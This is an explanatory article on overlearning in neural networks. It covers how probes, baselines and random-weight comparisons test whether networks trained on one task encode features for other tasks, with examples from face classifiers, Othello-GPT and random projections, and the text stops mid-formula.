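# Do neural networks trained on one task learn features useful for unrelated tasks?

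## What would it mean for a network to learn more than its task requires?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. Training adjusts the network's many constants, called weights, until its outputs agree with a set of labelled examples. Each label names one thing about its example, but researchers keep finding information about other things in trained networks. For example, a network trained to tell men's faces from women's often carries enough information to tell individuals apart. Song and Shmatikov (2019) named this overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*.

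Such surplus information helps with transfer, where an engineer reuses part of a trained network for another task, usually by training a new output layer. It may also contribute to unintended generalisation, where a trained network gains an ability or behaviour that its training objective did not specify. But people can mean different things when they say a network "has learned" an extra property, and an experiment that establishes one often does not settle the others.

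### A cat-or-dog classifier

In *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, Mohamud and Brink (2025) imagine two engineers. Alice trains a network to tell cats from dogs. Bob retrains only its last layer to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, and gets remarkable accuracy. Bob may just have been lucky. If most of the dogs were outdoors and most of the cats indoors, a network that could tell cats from dogs could already sort most of the scenes correctly.

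Each layer of Alice's network computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The vector of all the numbers a layer produces for one photograph is that layer's representation of the photograph. In image networks, many layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Each such set of weights produces a grid of values across the image, called a feature map, and a layer produces many feature maps. Mohamud and Brink's convolutional network has 32 in its first layer and 1,024 in its sixth.

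A feature, unlike a feature map, is a property of the photograph that an observer can recover from the representation, such as the animal's species or the setting. It may be spread over many feature maps. Experimenters usually look for a feature with a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the representation. To test for the setting, the experimenter freezes Alice's network, runs photographs through it, collects the representation at one layer and trains the probe to predict "indoors" or "outdoors" from those numbers alone. The decodability of the setting at that layer is the probe's accuracy on new photographs, compared with a stated baseline. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that this accuracy depends on the probe and its training data, as well as on the network under study and that network's training data.

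A network is unlikely to discard the setting for lack of capacity. Modern networks are usually over-parameterised, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit their training data. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, illustrate this with AlexNet, an early image classifier that can fit a training set even when the labels are random.

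The photographs need some care. Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, built a cat-versus-dog task from real pictures tagged as indoor or outdoor, and treated indoor cats and outdoor dogs as the majority. In one version of their training data the exceptions made up 12%. Anyone who knows the species in that set can guess the setting correctly 88% of the time without looking at the picture, so a probe that scored 88% on similar data would show nothing beyond what the cat-or-dog label already gives away. The species carries no hint of the setting only when the same proportion of cats as of dogs is indoors. The simplest such case is a balanced set, with equal numbers of all four combinations. (Real tags are also noisy. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves MetaShift out of its benchmark because a manual check of the cat and dog pictures turned up many wrong labels.)

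### Four claims that get run together

Suppose that Alice's photographs are balanced. "Her network has learned about the setting" could then mean any of these:

- Survival: the representation still contains some information about the setting.
- Readability: a simple probe can extract it.
- Training gain: it is easier to extract than it was before training.
- Use: the network's cat-or-dog output depends on it.

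The claim that information about a photograph's setting survives in a layer is weak. The mutual information between two quantities is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. By the data processing inequality, no computation on a photograph can increase its mutual information with the setting. The pixels therefore hold at least as much information about the setting as any layer does, and a layer that only scrambled the pixels reversibly would hold exactly as much. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a lossless representation.

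Readability brings in the limits of the reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use intercepted, encrypted messages as their example. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but a reader who cannot break the cipher gets nothing from them. Decryption adds no Shannon information and makes all the difference. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a fixed family of predictors, and on that measure computation can create it. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, give a version that anyone can compute from a probe:

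$$I_u(Z;Y) = H(Y) - L_{CE}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the property before looking at the representation $Z$, and $L_{CE}$ is the probe's cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer on test data. If the photographs are split evenly between the two settings, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit, so a probe with a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits has extracted 0.7 bits.

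Kleinman and colleagues prove that this quantity never exceeds the true mutual information. A successful probe therefore shows that information about a property has survived to that layer and can be read there. The information may still be present when a linear probe fails, because the failure shows only that the property was not linearly readable at that layer. *Excess Separability* (2026) repeats this caution in a summary of what probes can show.

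Training gain is probably closest to what most people mean by "learned", but probing only the trained network cannot measure it. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) reports that colour, shape and texture could be decoded better than chance from the upper layers of untrained networks with random weights. If the setting of a photograph can also be decoded from an untrained network, Alice's training may have contributed little to a good probe score.

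Use is a separate question, because it concerns Alice's output and a probe bypasses her output layer. Liang and Zou's experiment gives some behavioural evidence about use. They tested ordinarily trained cat-or-dog classifiers on a balanced set of photographs. When the exceptions made up 12% of the training data, average accuracy was 84.0% and accuracy on the worst group was 71.5%. When they made up 1%, the figures were 75.9% and 56.2%. We would expect this drop if the classifiers relied on the setting, although having few training examples of a group also lowers accuracy on it.

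### Three meanings of "unrelated"

In the most exact sense, a feature is irrelevant to a task if it is statistically independent of the training labels, meaning that knowing the label doesn't change the probability of the feature. Achille and Soatto call anything that affects the input but is independent of the label a nuisance. Whether a feature is independent of the label depends on the dataset. In a collection of cat and dog photos, for example, the setting is a nuisance if both animals appear in each setting equally often, but a strong clue if they mostly appear in different settings.

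Researchers can also vary how strongly the two sets of labels depend on each other. Mohamud and Brink placed pairs of digit images side by side and gave Alice the labels for the left digit and Bob those for the right. With probability β they chose a right digit with the same label as the left one, and otherwise they drew it at random. Both digits then have any given value with probability β/10 + (1 − β)/100. Subtracting the 1/100 expected by chance and dividing by the variance of 9/100 gives a correlation of exactly β.

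A feature can be independent in this sense and still be useful for the task. Kleinman and colleagues trained networks on a task borrowed from neuroscience, in which the subject sees a checkerboard of red and green squares and must reach towards whichever of two targets has the board's dominant colour. The targets swap sides at random, so the correct direction is independent of the dominant colour, but it cannot be worked out without it. Finding such a feature in a middle layer therefore does not show that the network has learned more than the task requires, because the network needs the colour until it has computed the direction.

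Some attributes look unrelated but cannot be independent. Song and Shmatikov measure association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, and report 0.035 for gender and race in one set of face photographs. For gender and identity in another set they report 0.044, which is hard to reconcile with the data. If each person has a single gender label, identity determines gender and the value should be 1. In that case, the surplus is whatever the representation holds about who the person is beyond their gender.

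"Unrelated" can also mean that two tasks have different subject matter. Mohamud and Brink trained a network to tell cats from dogs, reached about 94% accuracy, and then tested it on pairs of other objects from a different collection. Without retraining, it separated camels from beds, and cattle from beds, very well. It did slightly worse than guessing at separating coffee from coins until they retrained the output layer. They suggest that dogs, camels and cattle mostly appear outdoors, while cats and beds mostly appear indoors. That is plausible, but they could not calculate a correlation because the photographs in one collection are not labelled for the other's categories. Tasks with different subject matter can still share a cue, such as the background.

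In the widest sense, unrelated tasks can involve different kinds of data, such as heart signals and speech. The two share no objects or backgrounds, so anything that carries over must be more abstract, perhaps a way of handling any signal that unfolds over time. Mohamud and Brink cite work from 2021 in which pre-training on language improved performance on images and on protein folding.

A result about one of these meanings is weak evidence about the others. At zero correlation, Mohamud and Brink's Bob could retrain the output layer of a fully connected network and score far above the 10% that guessing gives. He reached about 49% when both digits were handwritten and 69% when Alice's were house numbers and his were handwritten, but only 19 to 20% when his were house numbers. (Alice's weights on his half of the image started at zero in these runs; starting them at random gave similar scores.)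 How easy Bob's digits are to read seems to explain this pattern better than similarity between the two halves, which does not fit it.

### Why the training loss leaves room for surplus

A network that learned only what its task requires would produce what Achille and Soatto call a minimal sufficient representation, which keeps all of the input's information about the label and nothing else. Suppose the network turns a photograph $x$ with label $y$ into a representation $z$, and let $I$ denote mutual information. The representation is sufficient if $I(z;y) = I(x;y)$, meaning that it has lost no information about the label. It is minimal if it has the smallest $I(z;x)$ of all sufficient representations.

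They also prove that, for a sufficient representation and any nuisance $n$,

$$I(z;n) \le I(z;x) - I(x;y).$$

In the balanced example, with every animal clearly visible, $I(x;y)$ is 1 bit. A sufficient representation that holds exactly 1 bit about the photograph can't also encode the setting, but one that holds 2 bits could encode it in full. When species and setting are correlated, even a minimal representation carries some information about the setting, but only what can be inferred from the species. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) gives a version of the condition that covers this case: once the label is known, no other factor influences the representation.

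Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct label. Losing information about the species makes that probability worse, so the loss favours sufficiency. Suppose that Alice's last layer produces two numbers, one positive for dogs and the other positive for outdoor scenes, and that her output layer gives the outdoor number a weight of zero. Deleting the outdoor number would change neither the outputs nor the loss. Training also sends no correction back through that number, so the loss does not remove it.

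The argument depends on the representation having more numbers than the task needs. In Mohamud and Brink's smallest model, the representation is a single number, a weighted sum of a species signal and a setting signal. Any weight on the setting disturbs the prediction, and when the signals are uncorrelated, training drives that weight to zero. Real networks are much wider. The last layer of ResNet-18, a standard image network, holds 512 numbers, far more than a choice between two labels needs.

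To demand minimality outright, one has to add a term. The information bottleneck objective, which Achille and Soatto build on, is

$$H(y|z) + \beta\, I(z;x),$$

where $H(y|z)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains given the representation, and β (unrelated to the β of the digit experiment) sets the price of every bit kept about the input. The first term corresponds to the usual cross-entropy. Plain training leaves out the second.

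Other parts of the training procedure can still lead a network to discard information its task doesn't require, and Achille and Soatto argue that noise during training does this. Kleinman and colleagues tested the effects of batch size and learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights. They merged the ten classes of a standard image set into two groups and trained ResNet-18 to name the group. With batches of 128 images or fewer and a large learning rate, the last layer ended up with almost no usable information about the original class beyond what the group implied. With larger batches or a small learning rate, the extra information remained. The loss function was the same throughout, so it alone cannot determine whether a network discards the extra information.

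### The comparisons a claim needs

Suppose a probe on Alice's last layer correctly identifies the setting of 80% of the photographs in a balanced set of new ones. The meaning of that result depends on what we compare it with.

| Comparison | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chance or majority guessing | Survival and readability | Whether the photographs, the architecture or training made the setting readable |
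| The same kind of probe on raw pixels | Whether the network's layers made the setting easier to read | Whether training was responsible |
| The same architecture with random weights | Training gain | Whether the output uses the setting |
| A network trained on indoors versus outdoors | How far the surplus falls short of deliberate training | Whether Alice's training produced the surplus |

Guessing is a harder baseline to beat when categories are uneven. For example, always guessing the most common race in Song and Shmatikov's face data is right 42.5% of the time. When the property is correlated with the label, the fair baseline is guessing the property from the label, as with the 88% above.

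A linear probe on pixels usually has many more weights to fit than a probe on a late layer, because a picture contains more numbers, so it overfits more easily. Part of any advantage for the representation may therefore come from its smaller size. Comparing against a random-weight network avoids most of this problem, since the layer has the same width in both networks. If a probe on the random network scores 78%, Alice's training accounts for only two points of the 80%. If it scores 90%, training made the setting harder to read, even though 80% is still well above chance. Hermann and Lampinen found that second pattern for features uncorrelated with the label.

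A network trained to predict the setting provides an upper benchmark for accuracy. If it reaches 97%, the photographs contain much information about the setting that Alice's last layer does not make easily available. If it also reaches only 80%, the pictures or their tags are probably limiting accuracy. Researchers can also compare the two networks' whole representations without choosing a property in advance, using scores such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures from 0 to 1 how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs.

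Hewitt and Liang add a control task with randomised labels, which the probe can solve only by memorising, and subtract its score on that task from its score on the real property. They designed this check for words, which recur between training and test data. When photographs never recur, testing the probe on new ones largely guards against memorisation too.

None of these comparisons tests whether the network uses the information about the setting. To test that, someone has to change that information inside the representation and see whether the cat-or-dog answer changes. Belinkov describes experiments on language models in which researchers removed a property such as part of speech from the representation and measured how much worse the model did at its original task. High probe accuracy for a property did not reliably predict a large drop in performance.

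## What can be read out of a network trained for something else?

Song and Shmatikov tested for overlearning on seven datasets. For each one, they trained a network on one label, then trained a probe to predict a different attribute from the network's last hidden layer. Their face networks were small, with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones that reduced a picture of 50 by 50 pixels to 64 numbers. The probe had two hidden layers, with 256 and 128 units, so it could find patterns that a linear probe would miss. They trained it on half as many labelled examples as they had used to train the network.

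| Network's task | Attribute probed | Cramér's V | Guessing | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from faces (UTKFace) | Race | 0.035 | 42.52% | 62.18% |
| Gender, from faces (FaceScrub) | Identity | 0.044 | 1.42% | 33.65% |
| Indoor or outdoor, from photographs (Places365) | Scene type | 0.052 | 1.37% | 31.03% |
| Mortality risk, from medical records (Health) | Age range | 0.149 | 16.00% | 32.52% |
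| Author's age, from tweets | Author | 0.134 | 6.93% | 38.46% |
| Review score, from Yelp reviews | Author | 0.033 | 15.88% | 33.09% |
| Identity, from photographs of heads (PIPA) | Whether two heads come from one photograph | not given | 68.50% | 87.95% |

Every probe did better than guessing. The race result is the easiest to interpret because gender and race are nearly independent in UTKFace, a collection of over 23,000 faces.

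Identity determines gender, so identity needs a stricter baseline, one that uses gender to guess the person. If always guessing the most common of FaceScrub's 500 people is right 1.42% of the time, none of them appears in more than 1.42% of the test photographs. Guessing the most common man for every man and the most common woman for every woman would then be right at most 2.84% of the time. The probe's accuracy of 33.65% is far higher.

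The scene result has two problems. Song and Shmatikov used 200 photographs of each of 365 scene types, so a single guess should be right 0.27% of the time, not 1.37%. The higher figure is 5/365, which suggests that they counted an answer as correct if the true scene was among the probe's top five, although they don't say so. If so, knowing whether the scene was indoors would raise the score for guessing to 10/365, or 2.74%, still far below 31.03%. The larger problem is that the network's convolutional layers came from a copy of AlexNet that had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by the objects in them, so the indoor/outdoor labels may have contributed very little. The PIPA network also started with layers trained on ImageNet.

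Race was still readable from gender networks that Song and Shmatikov trained on faces of a single race. They probed these networks using faces of four races. The probe, which still needed labelled examples of all four, identified race with an accuracy of 61.95% when the network had trained only on White faces, 61.99% for Black faces, 60.85% for Asian faces and 60.81% for Indian faces. Song and Shmatikov conclude that a network can learn to recognise attributes that its training data never represented.

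Another explanation is that the network may never have learned much about race, and skin colour may pass through almost any set of filters. Removing all racial variety from the training images lowered the score by at most 1.4 points. Hermann and Lampinen also found that colour can be read from random networks, which makes this explanation a serious possibility. Ruling it out would require an untrained baseline for the probes, which Song and Shmatikov did not measure.

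### Independent labels can share cues

Even if training did make an attribute easier to read from the network, the network may not have learned anything outside its task, because two labels can be independent of each other and still depend on the same measurements.

Suppose that two measurements of a face, $u$ and $v$, are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. The training label is positive when $u + v > 0$, and the attribute is present when $u - v > 0$. The sum and the difference are uncorrelated:

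$$\mathrm{Cov}(u+v,\; u-v) = \mathrm{Var}(u) - \mathrm{Var}(v) = 0.$$

For bell curves of this kind, zero correlation implies independence, so the label carries no information about the attribute and Cramér's V is zero. But if a layer of the network measures $u$ and $v$ separately before the network adds them, a linear probe on that layer can recover the attribute from their difference. A probe on a later layer that holds only the sum would fail.

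Real cues can be just as ambiguous. Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues (2024), in *SnatchML*, looked up which faces a gender network placed closest together and found that they often shared moustaches or glasses. They describe both features as unrelated to gender. That may be true of glasses, but a moustache is a very good clue to gender, so training on gender should teach a network to detect moustaches, which also help to tell one man from another.

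If tasks share measurements in this way, reusing a network should save training data. Song and Shmatikov kept the trained convolutional layers of their image and text networks, replaced the later layers with random ones, and trained the result to predict the attribute on 2 to 10% as much data as the original task had used. They compared this reused network with one trained from scratch on the same small set. The reused network was better at predicting identity in FaceScrub by 7.0, 15.1, 7.0, 11.8 and 9.4 points as the set grew from 2% to 10%. The uneven gains suggest several points of noise, but the reused network did better at every size. Its advantage in predicting who wrote a tweet was between 7 and 13 points.

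The gains for race were much smaller, between 0.3 and 4.7 points. A probe could predict race from the gender network about 20 points better than guessing, but reusing that network's convolutional layers was only slightly better than learning race from scratch. Age in the medical records showed essentially no gain (from −1.2 to +0.4 points). According to the paper, reused models always did better, but three of the five Health results are negative. Age was probably already easy to infer from the 112 other items in each record, and training on mortality risk didn't make it any easier.

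These comparisons are the study's best evidence that training contributed something, at least for identity and authorship. They can't show that the gender network had learned about identity specifically, because filters useful for faces in general would produce the same gain.

### Reading an attribute from the nearest example

Ghorbel and colleagues used a much simpler reader, with no training at all. They stored the representations of a few reference images whose attributes they knew, in the basic version one for each category, and gave every new image the attribute of its nearest reference:

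$$\hat{s}(x) = s_p, \qquad p = \arg\min_i \; d\big(z(x_i),\, z(x)\big).$$

Here $z$ is the representation, $x_i$ is a reference image with attribute $s_i$, and $d$ is a distance such as Euclidean distance. Unlike a trained probe, the nearest-reference rule cannot give more weight to the few numbers that carry an attribute, so it works well only when the attribute strongly affects the overall distance between two representations.

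One study trained four kinds of network on UTKFace to predict age, gender or ethnicity, then read the other two attributes from each network. The ranges below cover all four architectures and use hidden-layer representations.

| Attribute read | Network's task | Nearest reference | Random choice | Networks trained for the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, six groups | Gender | 35.0–45.2% | 16.6% | 63.5–70.5% |
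| Age, six groups | Ethnicity | 34.6–43.6% | 16.6% | 63.5–70.5% |
| Gender | Age | 57.4–62.7% | 50% | 84.8–89.7% |
| Gender | Ethnicity | 54.1–61.1% | 50% | 84.8–89.7% |
| Ethnicity, five groups | Age | 34.6–41.5% | 20% | 72.6–78.5% |
| Ethnicity, five groups | Gender | 31.0–40.9% | 20% | 72.6–78.5% |

Gender is the hardest of the three to predict, and accuracy falls further when the rule uses only the networks' output scores. With the ethnicity networks' outputs, the rule is right between 52.9% and 54.9% of the time. Always guessing the more common gender is right 52.27% of the time in Song and Shmatikov's copy of the same dataset, so the rule barely improves on that guess.

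The ethnicity scores are all below the 42.52% that always guessing the largest group would achieve in that copy, though they are above the 20% expected from uniform guessing. The representations may still carry some signal, because the nearest-reference rule ignores how common each group is, but beating a uniform guess is poor evidence of it.

The result also depends heavily on the method used to read out the information. Ghorbel and colleagues trained a small network to read ethnicity from gender networks, and it reached 44 to 51%, compared with 28 to 29% for the nearest-reference rule on the gender networks' outputs.

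They had more success with chest X-rays. The networks had learned to separate pneumonia from healthy lungs, and the rule had to classify an infection as viral or bacterial. Using a hidden layer, it was right 75 to 79% of the time in three convolutional architectures. All the pneumonia images have the same training label, so the label doesn't distinguish the two types. But responding to the signs of each type would help a network detect both, and the two tasks are about as closely related as two tasks can be.

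The baseline was again an even guess, with no figure for how common each type was. The scores from output layers were also unstable. ResNet-9 scores 76.4% in one table and 60.2% in another. Its accuracy on the original task also differs (85.3% and 83.0%), so these are probably separate training runs. If so, retraining the same network changed the score by 16 points. Ghorbel and colleagues also got high scores for some attributes from networks with random weights.

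### More recent measurements

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) repeats the basic finding with better-controlled data. It uses linear probes to predict a sensitive attribute from the last hidden layer of networks trained for other tasks. The number of training examples that break the usual pairing of label and attribute ranges from 25 to 2,500, at which point the two are balanced. The probes are scored by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example with the attribute above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

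On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, balancing the training data reduced the probes' AUC only from 0.982 to 0.972 in one architecture and from 0.944 to 0.942 in another. On chest X-rays it fell from 0.924 to 0.909 and from 0.877 to 0.758. On brain scans, the probes could still read the attribute after balancing, with an AUC of 0.756. Correlation with the label therefore explains some of what the probes found, but usually a small part. Deleting the attribute's direction from the representation left performance on the task unchanged, so the experimenters do not infer that the networks rely on the attribute.

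*Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) examines five large networks that were built to produce general-purpose representations of medical images and were not trained to predict sex. A classifier trained on those representations predicted the sex of people whose scans were not in its training data. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for men and for women, which is 50% for guessing) ranged from 68% to 91% on one set of scans and from 69% to 95% on another.

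This is a looser test than Song and Shmatikov's, because a network meant to describe scans in general has no single narrow label that sex could be independent of. But all five networks were given the same scans, so the gap between 68% and 91% must come from differences in the networks' training, architecture or representation size.

### Position, size and pose

Photographs of people and patients contain correlations that an experimenter can only partly remove. Hong and colleagues (2016), who were comparing the monkey visual system with artificial networks, generated their test images instead. They placed 64 three-dimensional objects from eight categories, such as cars, chairs and fruits, on unrelated background photographs, and chose each object's position, size and rotation at random. An object's category therefore does not predict its position in the resulting 5,760 images.

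Hong and colleagues studied a network trained only to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. Linear decoders estimated an object's position, size and pose better from the network's top hidden layer than from any earlier one, even though naming an object doesn't require knowing where it is. In recordings from monkeys, these properties were also easier to decode from a late visual area than from earlier ones.

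Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) offer a partial explanation in *Vision CNNs Trained to Estimate Spatial Latents Learned Similar Ventral-Stream-Aligned Representations*. They used a 3D graphics engine to make up to 100 million images of objects from 117 categories, again with random positions and backgrounds, and trained networks on different targets, such as only how far away the object was or only what it was. They also controlled how much the other properties varied in the training images. The networks represented an unlabeled property better when it varied more, though one might have expected them to learn to ignore it.

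That is hard to reconcile with the single-race test, in which removing the variation made almost no difference. Perhaps race in UTKFace is easier to read than the pose of an object, so a network doesn't need training on faces that vary in race, but neither experiment settles this.

Position is probably also useful for recognising objects. In *Category-Orthogonal Object Features Guide Information Processing in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Thorat et al. (2021) trained networks to categorise objects in cluttered scenes. The networks processed each image over several steps, feeding their own activity back in. Information about the object's location, orientation and scale increased over these steps in every layer, and manipulating that information significantly changed how well the networks categorised. Knowing where an object is helps to recognise it among distractors. Position, like the dominant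 colour in Kleinman and colleagues' checkerboard task, can therefore help a network find the answer even when it is independent of that answer.

### Othello: an unlabelled variable that the task needs

The board game Othello provides a clearer case of a network learning something useful that was not in its training labels. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game from the moves so far, each written only as a tile name such as "E3" or "F4". They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board.

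In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs on the board, which depend on the entire sequence of moves so far. After the model was trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the model, its error rate on the standard test games was still only 0.02%.

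They then trained probes to report whether each tile was black, white or empty. Answering "empty" every time gives an error rate of 47%. A probe with one hidden layer had an error rate of about 26% even on a network with random weights, because such a network still preserves some information about the moves. On the trained network, the error rate fell to 1.7% at the best layer. Since the architecture and the kind of probe were the same, training must account for most of the difference.

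Linear probes trained to classify discs as black or white seemed to fail, with errors that never dropped below 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. The model's representation records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe can read that accurately. Colour is harder to read because the players alternate, so the player about to move is black on one turn and white on the next. Working out a disc's colour therefore means combining its owner with whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two can do that.

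To test whether the model uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues chose a tile and adjusted the model's activations until the probe's output for that tile changed. They had to repeat the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers could still use unaltered information from earlier moves. If the representation affects the model's predictions, the model should predict moves that are legal on the altered board. The experiments indicated that they could control its predictions in this way. The 2023 work achieved the same control with simple vector addition.

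Othello-GPT is sometimes cited as a network that learned more than its training required, which is true in the sense that no label described the board. But its training objective rewards keeping track of the board, because the model would otherwise make illegal moves. Training a network to classify gender does not reward recognizing individuals in the same way.

Later studies have also reproduced the Othello result more thoroughly than most of the face results. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and developed highly similar board features. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier researchers had found linear representations of the board in a single-layer model.

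## How much of this is already present in an untrained network?

Li and colleagues compared their Othello model with an untrained one, but most of the face experiments had no such baseline. Ghorbel and colleagues went further than most by applying their nearest-reference rule to tasks that a network's training could hardly have prepared it for, and then to untrained networks.

They started with image classifiers trained on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then used a hidden layer's output to try to identify the digit in a handwritten image (MNIST), the person or expression in images of emotional faces (CK+), the person in portraits (Olivetti), and the object in small photographs of 100 classes (CIFAR-100). The last column of the table shows results from a plain network with three convolutional layers and random weights.

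| Read from the hidden layer | Guessing | ResNet-18, ImageNet | MobileNet, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit (MNIST) | 10% | 93% | 86% | 91% | 58% | 80% |
| Person (CK+) | 1.1% | 65% | 68% | 65% | 49% | 67% |
| Expression (CK+) | 16.6% | 56% | 48% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Person (Olivetti) | 2.5% | 91% | 76% | 94% | 49% | not given |
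| Object (CIFAR-100) | 1% | 23% | 15% | 13% | 7% | 5% |

The random network did about as well as the four trained networks at recognising people and expressions in CK+, and it beat one of them at reading digits by 22 points. These results, in the last column, weaken what would otherwise look like strong evidence in the first four rows that object classifiers also learn features useful for recognising digits and faces.

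The random network's results are labelled inconsistently, as coming from a randomly initialised network in the caption but from one trained on CK+ in the column headings. The caption is probably right, because the same kind of network identified expressions correctly about 97% of the time when Ghorbel and colleagues trained it on CK+, so 48% would be a strangely low score for its hidden layer.

We also can't subtract the last column from the others to measure the gain from training, because the architectures differ. Ghorbel and colleagues did test a randomly initialised ResNet-18 on CK+, MNIST and CIFAR-100, and describe the results as coherent with those from the trained networks. They also used t-SNE, a method that reduces long vectors to points on a two-dimensional map, to compare its representations of MNIST digits with those of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18. Both maps had distinct clusters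 for different digits. This comparison is properly matched because both networks have the same architecture, but a map of clusters is a much rougher measurement than an accuracy.

CIFAR-100 is the only row where three of the four trained networks are far ahead of the untrained one, with 13 to 23% against 5%. It is also the most closely related task in the table, since ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all consist of photographs labelled by what is in them. So training seems to have helped most where the new task resembled the old one.

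For the most distant pair of tasks, which came from outside vision, Ghorbel and colleagues trained three networks to classify heartbeats from electrical recordings, then used them to recognise spoken digits. The nearest reference was right 23 to 26% of the time, against 10% for guessing. One of the five nearest candidates was right 61 to 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing five different digits. They give no score for untrained versions of these networks, so we can't tell from this experiment whether learning about heartbeats helped with speech. Their explanation for unrelated tasks is that a trained network then behaves much like a random one.

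### Distances under a random projection

Random weights can be useful because they preserve the squared distance between inputs on average. Suppose a linear layer has $k$ outputs, each a weighted sum of the pixels, and we draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/k$. For two photographs $u$ and $v$, the squared difference in any one output averages $\|u-v\|^2/k$. Summing over all $k$ outputs gives an average of $\|u-v\|^2$, which is the squared distance between the original photographs.

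A single output gives a very noisy estimate of the distance between two pictures, but the noise averages out over many outputs. With $k$ outputs, the typical relative error in the squared distance is $\sqrt{2/k}$, or about 6% for 512 outputs. The weights contain no information about faces or digits, but they approximately preserve the distances between pictures, so whatever was easy to tell from those distances is still easy to tell from the outputs.

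Johnson and Lindenstrauss published the general result in 1984. One standard form of their lemma says that for any $n$ points and any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is a linear map into $k$ dimensions that satisfies

$$(1-\varepsilon)\|u-v\|^2 \le \|f(u)-f(v)\|^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\|u-v\|^2$$

for every pair of points, provided that

$$k \ge \frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3}.$$

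The proof works by drawing the map at random, and with a somewhat larger $k$ nearly every draw succeeds.

The Olivetti portraits make a convenient example. Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues (2024), in *Model for Peanuts*, an earlier version of the same study, describe them as 400 grey images, ten of each of 40 people, on a uniform black background. If we allow a distortion of 30%, the formula gives

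$$k \ge \frac{4\ln 400}{0.3^2/2-0.3^3/3} = \frac{23.97}{0.036} \approx 666.$$

666 numbers per portrait are enough to keep all 79,800 pairwise squared distances within 30% of their original values. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the pictures, so portraits of a million pixels would also need no more than 666.

A 30% distortion in squared distance means that ordinary distances are multiplied by a factor between 0.84 and 1.14. The nearest reference picture is certain to stay nearest if the runner-up was at least 36% further away to begin with. If the gap was smaller, the order may change, although most pairs will be distorted by much less than the worst case. Limiting the distortion to 10% would raise the bound to 5,136 dimensions, which is more than the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 portrait.

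The same arithmetic suggests why hidden layers usually gave better results than output scores. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten outputs, and for a random projection into ten dimensions the typical error in a squared distance is 45%. For the 1,000 outputs of an ImageNet classifier it is 4.5%. Using the outputs instead of the hidden layer cost the ImageNet ResNet-18 only 2 points on MNIST and 4 on Olivetti, but it cost the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 29 and 30 points. (The CIFAR-10 MobileNet lost only 1 and 6, so the number of outputs can't be the whole story, and trained outputs are not random projections anyway.)

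### What changes when the layers are nonlinear

The lemma is about linear maps, but neural networks apply a nonlinear function after each layer, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Ghorbel and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma therefore can't rigorously explain random networks.

*Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein, 2015) proves that the input of a random nonlinear layer can be recovered from its output, up to an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. A ReLU sets about half of the outputs to zero, but the rest are still weighted sums of the input, and enough of them determine the input.

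The number of outputs needed to recover the input depends on the data. The recovery error is of order $\omega/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of outputs and $\omega$ is the dataset's average width along a random direction. For data in $L$ bell-shaped clusters of dimension $d$, $\omega$ is at most of order $\sqrt{d+\log L}$. A set of photographs that varies in only a few ways therefore needs far fewer outputs than each photograph has pixels. Giryes and colleagues exclude the final layer of a classifier, which usually has too few outputs to recover the input.

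They also worked out what one random ReLU layer does to distances, and here they made an error that later work inherited. Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, give the correct average. If $\rho$ is the ReLU, $M$ the random weights and $\theta$ the angle between two inputs, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\rho(Mx)-\rho(My)\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x-y\|^2-\|x\|\,\|y\|\,\psi(\theta),$$

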